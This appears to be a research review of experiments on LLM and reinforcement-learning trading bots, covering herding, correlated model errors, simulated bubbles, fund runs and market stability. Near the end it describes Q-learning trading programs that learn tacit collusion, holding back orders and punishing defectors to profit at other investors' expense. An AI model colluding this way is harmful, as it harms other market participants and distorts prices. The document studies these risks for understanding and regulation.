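Herding generally remained rare when Hansen and Lee changed the experiment. With slow prices, there was no herding when each session had 20 trades instead of 8, and herding occurred in 0.3% of decisions when there were ten sessions instead of four. Changing the models' temperature, a setting that controls how much their answers vary, did not affect herding.

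### Why the bots ignored one another

A simple mistake explains much of this behaviour. Because signals were right 70% of the time, the models often valued the asset at 70 lire after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, regardless of what other traders had done.

A bot that makes this mistake buys on white and sells on blue as long as the price is between 30 and 70. If the price is exactly 70, it sees no profit in buying on white and doesn't trade. Above 70, it sells on either signal, and below 30 it buys on either signal, which makes it a contrarian. In one session, after several sales had pushed the price down to about 16, two bots chose to buy even on a blue signal. One gave the reason that the asset was still worth 30. It should have inferred from the earlier sales that the asset was probably worthless.

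When prices adjusted slowly, they stayed near 50, so the same mistake looked like good judgement. The bots almost always followed their signals, but herding would have paid better in 37% of their decisions. In one case, the price was 62 after four of the six previous traders had bought, one had sold and one had not traded. Claude 3.7 planned to sell if its signal was blue, expecting to make about 32 lire. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth about 83 even with a blue signal, so Claude should have expected to lose about 21 lire.

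Hansen and Lee also tested a fixed price, as in the example of the third investor who should buy despite her bad signal. The bots followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, so a bot in her place would almost certainly have sold.

To see why the bots ignored other traders, Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 classify the models' explanations for their decisions. In about 63% of the explanations, the models valued the asset from the signal alone. With slow prices, they considered earlier trades or the market trend in fewer than 10%. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may not have caused its decision, but here the reasoning fits the trades, except in Llama's case. With slow prices, Llama considered the trend or earlier trades in 31% of its explanations and rarely relied on the signal alone, yet it never herded.

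The models may also have recognised the experiment. Their instructions said they were taking part in a study at University College London, and their training data may well have included the original paper. Exposure to the paper could have helped them learn to follow their signals, though they evidently didn't learn from it when herding is profitable.

These results are therefore only partly reassuring. If bots avoid herding because they can't work out what other trades reveal, more capable bots may herd more. All four models tested date from 2024 or early 2025. Repeating the experiment with the models that Robinhood offered this year, such as GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, would be cheap and help show whether herding increases with ability.

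### Telling a bot to herd

The models behaved much as before when Hansen and Lee told them to act as professional traders trained to maximise their firm's profits. When each lira was worth £1 million and prices adjusted slowly, the models herded in 0.4% of decisions.

A more explicit prompt had a large effect. Whenever herding would pay, Hansen and Lee told the models that it was "optimal to follow the herd" and whether to buy or sell. With slow prices, the bots herded in 47% of decisions overall. Claude 3.5 and Llama each did so in 75% and Claude 3.7 in 40%. Nova Pro never herded, and usually traded when its signal agreed with the advice and did nothing when it didn't.

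Hansen and Lee describe this as guiding the bots towards profit-maximising decisions, but the bots didn't have to work out when herding was profitable. An owner couldn't guide her bot this way, because she doesn't know when following the market will be profitable. She could still tell it to follow the crowd, and these results suggest that some models would mostly do so.

The bots' average expected profit rose from 3.8 lire to 15 with the explicit prompt. The second figure is probably too high, because the formula behind it treats every earlier purchase as evidence of a good signal, even when the bot was told to buy regardless of its signal.

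Herding can also move prices towards an asset's true value faster, though at some risk. Hansen and Lee simulated markets of 100 trades based on the decisions they had observed. With slow prices, the bots told when to herd typically brought the price to the true value sooner than the ordinary bots or the professionals did. In three-quarters of the runs, the final price was within 0.13 lire of the true value. But a cascade could start from a wrong signal, and in the worst run the price was off by 99.99 lire, almost the largest error possible.

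The colours of the signals also affected the bots' decisions. When red meant that the asset was probably valuable and green that it was probably worthless, the share of herding decisions with slow prices rose to 9%, mainly because of Llama. In one case, Llama chose to buy at a price of 99 despite a bad (green) signal, citing the rising price and other traders' purchases. Claude 3.5 didn't herd, but it traded against its signal every time. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, behaved much as before.

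### Why other tests find more following

A bot may ignore other people's trades but still follow their opinions. *Fin-Bias* tested this with 8,868 analyst reports on companies. The researchers showed language models the reports with the analyst's real rating, a fake rating or no rating, and asked the models for their own ratings. The models tended to follow the rating in the text.

One likely reason is that a rating is much easier to use than a list of trades. To learn from the trades in Hansen and Lee's experiment, a bot had to infer each trader's signal and combine it with its own, whereas an analyst's "bullish" rating already states a conclusion. Following the analyst is closest to herding when a model rates a company "bearish" from the report alone, then switches to "bullish" when it is given the analyst's rating.

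This matters for retail bots because much of what they read is opinion. For instance, a tool on Robinhood shows bots which stocks are gaining attention on social media. A bot might follow a feed that describes a share as popular, even if it would learn nothing from a list of purchases.

The effect of such text also seems to depend on the model. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with 15 bots that ran on small, freely downloadable models. In one test, a company announced that it was issuing new shares, and the text included interpretations of the news and a description of what some traders were doing. After the announcement, the bots only bought when they all ran on Mistral and only sold when they all ran on Qwen.

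Li and Bandyopadhyay say they weren't testing herding. The bots didn't see a list of one another's trades, and they could learn almost nothing from the price, which stayed between 99.5 and 100 because the supply of other orders was so large. The test can't establish whether the description of other traders caused the difference. But if models can respond to the same text in opposite ways, a result from one model is weak evidence of how another will behave.

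In a real market, bots usually see price movements rather than a list of who bought and sold. The contrarian bots in Hansen and Lee's experiment bought after large falls, which would tend to slow a fall. The paper *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates bots that sell when prices fall, which makes a crash worse. It also states, citing other research, that LLM bots "inherit and amplify herding". But Hansen and Lee distinguish herding from trading on past prices alone, so selling after a fall isn't necessarily herding.

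Some of the disagreement arises because researchers also use "herding" to mean correlated decisions. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, for instance, varied how many documents the bots had in common and didn't let them communicate.

Hansen and Lee's experiment largely avoided such overlap by drawing a separate signal for each trader. The signals tended to agree because they concerned the same asset, but their errors were independent, so one trader's wrong signal didn't make the next trader's more likely to be wrong. Retail bots that run on the same model and read the same article don't make independent errors.

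## Do bots make the same mistakes without following one another?

Suppose 10,000 bots value the same share without seeing what the others do. If their mistakes are independent, about half will overvalue the share and half will undervalue it, so most of their mistaken orders will cancel out, but if their mistakes are correlated, most of the bots will err on the same side and trade in the same direction. Researchers have measured such correlations in trading scenarios, forecasts and quizzes and have usually found them to be high, though there is almost no evidence from real accounts.

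### Why more bots don't cancel out a shared mistake

Suppose each bot's estimate of a share's true value has an error that averages zero and has variance *s*². Variance is the average squared error, so if *s* is $10, a typical error is about $10. Let *r* be the average correlation between two bots' errors. It is 0 if the bots' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. *N* bots have *N* variances of *s*² and, counting each pair twice, *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Averaging divides the total error by *N*, which divides its variance by *N*²:

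variance of the average error = [*Ns*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*rs*²] / *N*² = (1 − *r*)*s*²/*N* + *rs*²

As more bots join, the first part shrinks towards zero, but the second part, *rs*², stays the same. If the errors were independent, the variance would be *s*²/*N*. A group of *N* correlated bots is therefore only as accurate as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For 100 bots with a correlation of 0.48, that is 100/48.52, or about two.

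| Number of bots | Typical error of their average, *r* = 0 | Typical error of their average, *r* = 0.48 | Independent bots they are worth, *r* = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | 1 |
| 10 | $3.16 | $7.29 | 1.9 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $6.97 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | $0.10 | $6.93 | 2.1 |

Prices respond to the bots' combined orders, so a shared error does more damage as the number of bots grows. Suppose each bot buys one extra share for every dollar it overvalues the company, and sells one extra share for every dollar it undervalues it. If 10,000 bots err independently, their mistakes typically add up to a net order of about 1,000 shares, compared with about 69,000 if their errors have a correlation of 0.48.

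### Seven models and 64 scenarios

The 0.48 in this example comes from an experiment on trading decisions. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 scenarios about a share. The scenarios differed in the recent price trend, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between the price and the fundamental value, which is what an asset is worth given its future payments. Each model answered every scenario five times, and Ross and colleagues averaged the five answers.

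They then estimated how strongly each model traded on the gap between price and value, and subtracted that part of its trades, leaving the part the gap doesn't explain. Finally, they measured how closely these remainders moved together across scenarios for each of the 21 pairs among the seven models.

A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce this below 0.010, and the ratio of the two figures gives a correlation of about 0.48 between the models' remainders.

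Pairs of more capable models also had significantly more correlated remainders, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability with a test of general knowledge and reasoning or with ratings from people who compared models' answers. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of the correlation.

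That conclusion is too strong for the data. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven models came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, far too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The evidence on capability is better, but it is weaker than its p-values of 0.001 or less suggest. Each model appears in six pairs, so the 21 pairs are not independent. The models also range from Llama 3.2 3B, which is very small, to Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the weakest models trade erratically, their trades will not resemble any other model's, and this alone could produce the trend. It would then be unclear whether the best models of late 2026 are more alike than those of a year earlier.

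The remainder isn't always a mistake either. Two bots that both rely on analysts will have correlated remainders even when the analysts are right. Averaging five answers removes some of the randomness in each, whereas a real bot trades on a single answer, so the correlation between real bots on different models might be lower than 0.48. It might well be higher for bots on the same model, which the experiment didn't compare.

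### Good information and bad information

Correlated bots can improve a market if what they share is correct. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one share whose fundamental value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were LLM bots that could see recent prices and a rough estimate of the fundamental value. All the bots in a run used the same model, and each set-up was run five times.

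With all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the fundamental value as bots replaced random traders. When only bots traded, the average gap between price and value was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller with models that placed larger orders. Gemini placed the largest orders for a given gap and so closed it fastest, although Sonnet is the most capable of the three.

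The bots were given an estimate of a share's fundamental value, a large advantage that real investors don't have. The experiment shows that bots will trade sensibly when given a good estimate, but producing one is much harder.

In a second experiment, every bot also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version, the commentary was generic and conflicting, and the bots still kept the price closer to its fundamental value than random traders did. In the other, the bots read in all eight pieces that the estimate was 25–30% too high and that they should trade on a lower figure.

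Suppose the fundamental value has just jumped to $120 and the price is still $100. A bot buys if it ignores the false commentary. If it believes the commentary, it lowers its estimate of the value to between $92 and $96, decides that the share is overpriced and sells. The more of these bots there were, the further the price strayed from the fundamental value. When only bots traded, the average gap was five to seven times as large as when all the traders were random. Every order moved the price towards the fundamental value when the commentary was generic, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when it was false.

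The size of this effect depends heavily on the experiment's design. The commentary was unanimous and constant, and it included an instruction, so the bots may have been following the instruction as well as relying on the commentary's claims. When only bots traded, there were no other investors to buy the underpriced shares, as a hedge fund might in a real market. Each version had only three runs per model, and no people read the same commentary for comparison. No run mixed models, so the experiment can't show whether a variety of bots would have done better.

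It does show that three models from two companies were swayed by the same false story, even though they had a good estimate of the value. Real news is rarely this one-sided, but it sometimes is for an hour or so after a convincing hoax.

### Quizzes and forecasts

Researchers have much more data on how models answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In a set of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, where the questions had more answer choices, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

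More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. This result, from far more models, supports Ross and colleagues' finding. The agreement may have an innocent explanation, however, because a good model gets the easy questions right, which leaves errors mostly on questions where one wrong answer is tempting. Some of the "errors" may also be correct answers that the answer key marks wrong, and good models would agree on those.

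Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised agreement between models by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer picked the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. An owner who thinks she has spread her money across two different bots could therefore be mistaken.

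Forecasting is more like investing than answering quiz questions is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 questions, such as whether an event would happen by a given date. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

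Part of that correlation comes from the events themselves. Suppose two forecasters independently and correctly conclude that an event has a 20% chance, and it happens. Both are off by 80 percentage points in the same direction, though neither made a mistake. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which would make even a huge crowd equivalent to only three to ten independent people. The comparison with bots is rough because the human figures come from other research, but the gap is large.

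All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The variance formula leaves this out because it assumes that errors average zero. Adding more bots doesn't cancel out a shared bias either.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six models on events from prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. The average correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 for events before their training ended and 0.62 for later events. A likely reason for the increase is that the models made similar cautious guesses when they lacked the answer. The higher figure is more relevant to trading, where the outcome always lies in the future.

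Other results seem to point the other way, though forecasts can differ a lot and still share an error. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave many models the same market data and news, and found large differences between their forecasts. Two versions of Llama 4 differed from each other more than any other pair of models except one. But if one bot puts the chance of a merger at 60% and another at 90%, both will pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the merger goes ahead, and both will lose their money if it fails.

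There is less work on share prices. McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, compared price forecasts by eight models from the United States, Europe and China for technology, car and communications companies. The forecasts were positively correlated, especially over short periods. McClellan didn't measure their accuracy, so the models may have agreed because they were right. Price forecasts can also look alike because they all start from today's price.

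*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) tested models' forecasts of company earnings against what the companies later reported. On average, the models' forecasts were slightly below the middle of the range of analysts' forecasts, but only 41% of them fell inside that range. Anchoring the models to the analysts' consensus brought more of their forecasts inside the range but made them less accurate. A broker that gave every bot the consensus figure might therefore make the bots' forecasts more alike and less accurate.

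### Does variety help?

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had small language models bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Ten copies of one model had a correlation of about 0.70, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. Using forty copies barely raised that number. Together, the ten copies were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

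Begin and colleagues trace much of this to preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which a model learns to give answers people prefer. They compared models before and after this stage and found that the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one about nine times larger. If this holds for commercial models, training a bot to give answers people prefer may also make its copies more likely to make the same mistakes.

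They then tried to make the bots more varied. The table also includes results from *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* for different companies. The table's last column is 1/*r*, the limit the formula approaches as the number of bots grows.

| Change | *r* before | *r* after | Most independent bots a large group could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models instead of copies of one (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.5 → 2.5 |
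| Different roles in the prompts, such as sceptic or specialist (Begin and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.7 → 2.3 |
| More random answers (Begin and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.54 | 1.2 → 1.9 |
| Claude paired with Qwen instead of with another Claude (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 1.3 → 1.9 |

Every change helped, but none came close to making the bots independent. When Begin and colleagues increased the randomness further, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%. Giving the bots different roles didn't reduce accuracy, which makes it the most attractive of these remedies, at least for small models on quiz questions. Many of the questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the models look more alike than they would on other subjects.

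Mixing models would help less than the first row suggests, because many bots would still share a model. If half of a large group used one model and half used another, about half of all pairs would share a model and have a correlation of 0.68, while the rest would have a correlation of 0.40. The average would be 0.54, making the group equivalent to at most 1.9 independent bots. With four equally popular models, it would be equivalent to at most 2.1.

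Ross and colleagues explain why using bots from different model families only partly reduces the errors they share. They divide a bot's error into a part shared by bots of the same family, a part shared by all bots and a part unique to that bot. Based on Begin and colleagues' figures, these parts would make up about 28%, 40% and 32% of the variance. Two bots from different families still share the second part, which comes from whatever all the bots face together, such as a misleading article.

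In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, this second part came mainly from the bots' starting portfolios. All the bots began with the same cash and shares, so they ran out of one or the other at about the same time. Real owners hold different portfolios, so their bots should be less likely to run out together. Owners also give their bots different mandates, although popular instructions that spread online would reduce that variety.

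Giving bots different data should in principle reduce the mistakes they still share when they run on different models. Current designs vary little in the data they use. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined 15 academic designs for trading bots and found that all 15 use past prices, 14 use news and 12 run on OpenAI's GPT-4 family. It also suggests that most home-made bots use the same few free data feeds. But a broker can't simply give each bot a random selection of the news, because some owners' bots would miss important articles.

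Mixing bots with other kinds of investor may work better than mixing bots with one another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined a system's forecasts with prices from busy prediction markets. The prices were more accurate than the system's forecasts, but a combination that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either, so the system's errors must have differed somewhat from the traders'. On another set of questions, where the system did better than the market, adding prices didn't help. If this carries over to shares, a moderate number of bots could make prices more accurate, but the benefit would fade as bots replaced other investors.

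An owner has some reason to want an unusual bot, because a trade that everyone makes pays less. But she doesn't consider what her trades cost others. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Penalize the Common Trade*, model this for investors who act on the same signal and push the price against one another. In their example with ten investors, each invests about 43% more than would be best for the group. A charge on each investor that grew with how much the others had invested in the same trade would remove the excess.

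Benhamou and colleagues, most of whom work at an investment firm, also tested a way to vary the trades rather than the models. Their program ranked ten funds by recent performance, then marked down those that had moved most closely with the rest. Between 2012 and July 2026, this would have cut the largest fall in the portfolio's value from 23.6% to 14.1%, with almost the same return for the risk taken. But the uncertainty is large, and the data are also compatible with no improvement. An owner could still put a similar rule in her bot's mandate, whatever model it runs on.

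### What real portfolios can show

The evidence from real investing is only indirect. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a strategy, studied by Didisheim and colleagues, that uses language models to extract information from news articles. In a test on past data, the strategy's Sharpe ratio over five-year periods peaked near 4.5, then gradually fell to between 2.1 and 2.5 in the years after 2018, when such models became widely available. Didisheim and colleagues attribute the decline to other investors using similar models.

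That is plausible, but the decline could have other causes, and it concerns professional investors before retail LLM bots existed. It doesn't show that investors made the same mistakes, since a strategy also earns less when many investors read the same news correctly. Xia and colleagues rightly describe simultaneous exits by similar bots as a plausible risk rather than a measured effect.

Public prices can't show whether bots make the same mistakes independently. Benhamou and colleagues point out that shares may fall together because bots are selling together or because bad news affects all the companies. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need to know what the bots hold and what orders they place.

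A broker already has those records. Suppose 1,000 bots at one broker trade the same share on the same morning. If each were independently as likely to buy as to sell, purchases and sales would typically differ by about 32 orders. A difference of 500 would be strong evidence that the bots were reacting to something in common. The broker could then check the price over the following days. If the price stayed at its new level, the bots had probably learned something true, but if it soon went back, they had probably made the same mistake. Repeating this for each model over a few hundred mornings would give the first estimate of *r* from trades made with real money.

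## What happens when bots trade with one another

When bots trade with one another, each bot's orders change the prices that the others see, so a mistake can grow from one round to the next. In simulated markets, some groups of bots pushed a share's price to many times its value, and others rushed to take their money out of a healthy fund. Trading programs have also learned to hold back their orders, which raised their profits at other investors' expense.

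### Which models form bubbles

In a bubble, an asset's price rises far above its fundamental value, often because buyers expect to sell for even more. Nobody knows that value for certain in a real market, so researchers build markets in which anyone can calculate it.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, gave each of 20 bots 100 units of cash and four shares to trade over 20 rounds, without borrowing. Each round, cash earned 5% interest and a share paid an average dividend of 0.7, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. At that price, the dividend gives the buyer a 5% return, the same as cash. At a price of 28, the return is only 2.5%, so buying makes sense only if someone will later pay more.

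Averaged over all the markets, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, as it often does in such experiments with people. But results varied widely between models. The table shows some of the markets in which all 20 bots ran on the same model. Ouyang and Sui report the average squared gap, and the typical gap is its square root.

| Model | Typical gap between the price and 14 |
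|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |

Llama 3.1 produced the worst mispricing of these models, while its successor produced almost none. A broker that updates the model its bots run on might therefore change how they behave as a group, for better or worse.

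The bots tended to expect recent price rises to continue. If the latest return was 10 percentage points higher, they forecast a return about 6 points higher over the next ten rounds. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. Their purchases then raised the price, which seemed to confirm the forecasts.

Ouyang and Sui report that the bots also showed the disposition effect, selling more readily when the price was above what they had paid. This would count against the claim that bots trade without human biases, but the test is flawed because it treats the shares each bot started with as bought at 14. A "gain" on those shares just means that they are overpriced, which is a good reason to sell. Ouyang and Sui allow for the bots' price forecasts, but that may not fully solve the problem.

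Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where expectations affect prices even more directly. In each of 50 rounds, six bots forecast the next price, and their average forecast set the current one:

current price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects a 5% interest rate, so the fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. If all six bots forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 500, the price is about 479, so a shared overestimate produces a price close to the forecast. Forecasts could not exceed 1,000, which limited the price to about 955.

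Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble only if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three rounds. The table shows the results when all six bots used the same model.

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Bubble in every run | o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B, OLMO-Think |
| Bubble in 40% of runs | Qwen3-32B |
| No bubble, but mostly biased forecasts | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1, Gemma, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMO-Instruct, R1-Llama, R1-Qwen |
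| Price at or very near 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash |

In the original experiment with people, five of the six groups formed a bubble.

Saxena and colleagues argue that models of middling ability caused the bubbles, because weaker models extrapolated trends too crudely to start one and the strongest calculated that the asset was worth 60. Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning. More capable models may therefore make a market less stable, at least up to a point.

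However, a model can price assets badly in one market and better in another. In Ouyang and Sui's market, GPT-4o Mini's typical error was about three-quarters of the share's value. In the market of Saxena and colleagues, it overpriced the asset by an average of only 26% and never formed a bubble. The experiment dates from 2008, so descriptions of it in the models' training data may also have helped them. Four of the better models could identify the experiment when asked, though one of them, o3, still formed a bubble every time.

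Earlier research was more reassuring. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found that LLM bots typically kept prices near the fundamental value and that most models forecast prices better than people did. The later studies suggest that these results depend heavily on the model and the market.

### Why sensible bots join in

Real bots don't all run on one model, so Saxena and colleagues also put six different models in the same market. In single-model markets, two of the six had always formed bubbles and two had kept the price at or near 60. The mixed market formed a bubble in about half of 50 runs with the same settings, sometimes after 25 fairly calm rounds.

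To find out how the sensible models had responded, the researchers put one GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash bot among five Qwen3-14B bots. Both models first forecast 60. But the bots earned points for accurate forecasts, and a forecast of 60 earns nothing when the price is 500, so both soon began to follow the trend.

Gemini worked out what the other bots would probably forecast. It earned an average of 536 points a round, compared with 388 for the Qwen bots around it, and made the bubbles form and burst slightly faster. GPT-5 Mini switched more gradually, which slowed the bubbles down, but it earned only 320 points while its Qwen rivals earned 406.

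Bubbles are easier to sustain in this market than in a real one because the bots only forecast. A bot that owned shares it valued at 60 could sell them at 500, and its sales would push the price down. Ouyang and Sui's bots could do this. When they put DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o Mini in the same market, prices stayed much closer to 14 than with GPT-4o Mini alone. But in some other pairings, mispricing was about as bad as with the worse model alone. This is probably partly because the bots couldn't sell borrowed shares, so once a sensible bot had sold its own, it could do nothing more to bring the price down.

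A bot may also join a bubble because of its owner's instructions. Lopez-Lira simulated trading in a share that started at $56, twice its fundamental value of $28. He instructed some bots to be optimistic and others to act as ordinary investors or market makers. Whether a bubble appeared depended on the mix of bots, and the bots followed their instructions even when doing so lost them money. If enough owners tell their bots to follow trends, a bubble could form even if every bot can calculate what the share is worth.

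Instructions can also calm a market. Ouyang and Sui found that bubbles shrank when they told every bot to concentrate on fundamental value and give less weight to recent prices, and grew when they encouraged trend-following. They suggest that regulators could require calming instructions in commercial trading bots. This is easy to do, but it would probably work less well outside the laboratory. Their bots could calculate fundamental value because they knew the dividend and the interest rate. A bot trading shares in a young technology company can't calculate its value this way. The owner's instructions might also contradict the required ones, in which case the bot could not follow both.

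### A run on a healthy fund

Investors can also lose money because they fear others will get out first. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested how bots behave in this situation, using a simulated fund with 50 investors who each hold one share. Thirty decide at the same moment whether to redeem (take their money out now) or stay. The other 20 always stay.

An investor who redeems gets 1. To pay her, the fund has to sell assets quickly at a poor price, which uses up assets worth 1.25. Those who stay share what is left once the fund's investments pay off. If *W* investors redeem, each investor who stays gets

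[(50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)] × 2*θ*

Here *θ* measures how strong the fund's investments are and ranges from 0.4 to 1 in the experiment. The table shows one investor's choice when *θ* is 0.6.

| Others who redeem | Payoff from staying | Payoff from redeeming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

She should stay if she expects fewer than 20 others to redeem, and redeem if she expects more. When *θ* is below 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do. When it is above about 0.76, staying is better even if all 29 others redeem. Between those levels, investors who expect a run have good reason to join it, though they would all be better off if everyone stayed.

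Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each action in each situation and, after every attempt, moves that score a little towards the payoff it received. It usually picks the action with the highest score but sometimes tries one at random, which it does less often as training goes on.

After 500,000 rounds of training, the Q-learning bots behaved sensibly as long as the fund never defaulted. They redeemed when *θ* was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was higher. Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default by making the fund's investments return 2 with probability *θ* and nothing otherwise. This leaves the average payoff unchanged, so it shouldn't affect an investor who cares only about averages. But the bots now redeemed until *θ* reached about 0.85, well into the range where staying is always better.

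The way the bots learned explains this. Suppose *θ* is 0.8 and a bot has correctly learned that staying pays 1.6 on average when nobody redeems. Each new payoff has a weight of 10%, so a default, which pays nothing, cuts the score for staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row reduce it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. The chance of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but it is almost bound to happen at some point in such long training. The bot then redeems, so it rarely receives the payoffs from staying that would correct its low score. As more bots redeem, staying does become less profitable for the rest.

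Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. The effect was smaller when investors lost less in a default. If they got back 0.75 instead of nothing, the bots switched to staying before *θ* reached 0.76.

### Why LLM bots were harder to predict

Anand and colleagues then replaced the Q-learning bots with 30 copies of DeepSeek R1, a language model that reasons step by step. These bots calculated average payoffs, so the risk of default barely affected their decisions. They all redeemed when *θ* was below 0.5 and all stayed when it was above 0.76.

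At intermediate values of *θ*, the bots disagreed. At 0.55, some stayed because they expected everyone else to. Others redeemed because they expected a run, thought the other investors were equally likely to stay or redeem, or wanted to avoid the worst outcome. All the bots had received the same description of the fund, and Anand and colleagues had set the temperature to zero to make the answers as uniform as possible. Bots that share a model may therefore act differently when a decision is finely balanced.

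The bots became more consistent when each received a slightly different estimate of *θ*. All 30 now reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below a certain threshold, as economic theory predicts. When *θ* was 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, but only because some had received higher estimates than others.

These bots reasoned much more carefully about other investors than the models in Hansen and Lee's trading experiment did. This may be partly because DeepSeek R1 is better at reasoning, but its instructions also stated how other investors' choices would affect its payoff. Anand and colleagues got similar results when they described the fund in ordinary words, though that description still warned that redemptions would hurt investors who stayed. A retail bot would have to infer this without being told.

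The LLM bots also made each decision without any experience of the fund. Retail bots can keep records of past trades, and after reading that it once lost everything by staying in a fund, a bot might become as cautious as the Q-learning bots. Anand and colleagues suggest studying bots that both reason and learn. They tested only one language model, so testing others would also be useful.

The same reasoning applies to bank runs and to stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that issuers try to keep at a fixed value, such as one dollar. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of this research, suggests that financial firms may need to know whether and how their customers use AI. A fund manager who knew only that many customers used bots couldn't tell whether to expect a full run or an unpredictable partial one.

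### How trading programs can collude without communicating

The Q-learning bots in the fund learned from bad luck to act in a way that hurt them all. In a share market, bots that learn from bad luck can instead profit at other people's expense.

Traders collude when they keep their profits high by not competing with one another. People usually need an agreement to do this, but Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that programs can learn to collude without exchanging messages. Their simulated traders use Q-learning and have private information about an asset's value. They trade repeatedly in a market that also includes participants who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value.

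A simplified example shows why bots earn more when they hold back. Suppose two bots know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| | Bot A buys | Bot B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 333 | 333 | $106.67 | $1,111 | $1,111 |
| Both hold back | 250 | 250 | $105.00 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
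| Only B holds back | 375 | 250 | $106.25 | $1,406 | $938 |

Both earn more if they hold back, but each could earn still more by breaking ranks, so collusion needs something to keep it going.

Punishment can deter bots from breaking a collusive arrangement. If the price rises to $106.25 instead of $105, B can infer that A has bought too much and return to competing for a while. A gained $156 by buying extra but now earns $139 less in each round than it would have by colluding, so after two rounds of punishment it has lost more than it gained. Dou and colleagues found that their programs learned strategies of this kind without being programmed to, but only when there was little random trading and the market was not too efficient at pricing the asset. If other people's orders often move the price by several dollars, B can't tell whether A bought extra or the price rose by chance.

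Programs can also end up colluding because they learn badly. Suppose a bot tries buying 375 shares, and other people happen to buy so many at the same time that the price reaches $115. The bot loses $1,875, whereas an order for 250 shares would have taken the price to only $113.75 and lost about $940. It lowers its score for large orders and may stop placing them before it learns that they are usually profitable. After a lucky result, it would have kept placing large orders and soon corrected its inflated score. Because only the mistakes that make large orders look bad tend to last, bots that all learn this way drift towards smaller orders, without watching or punishing one another.

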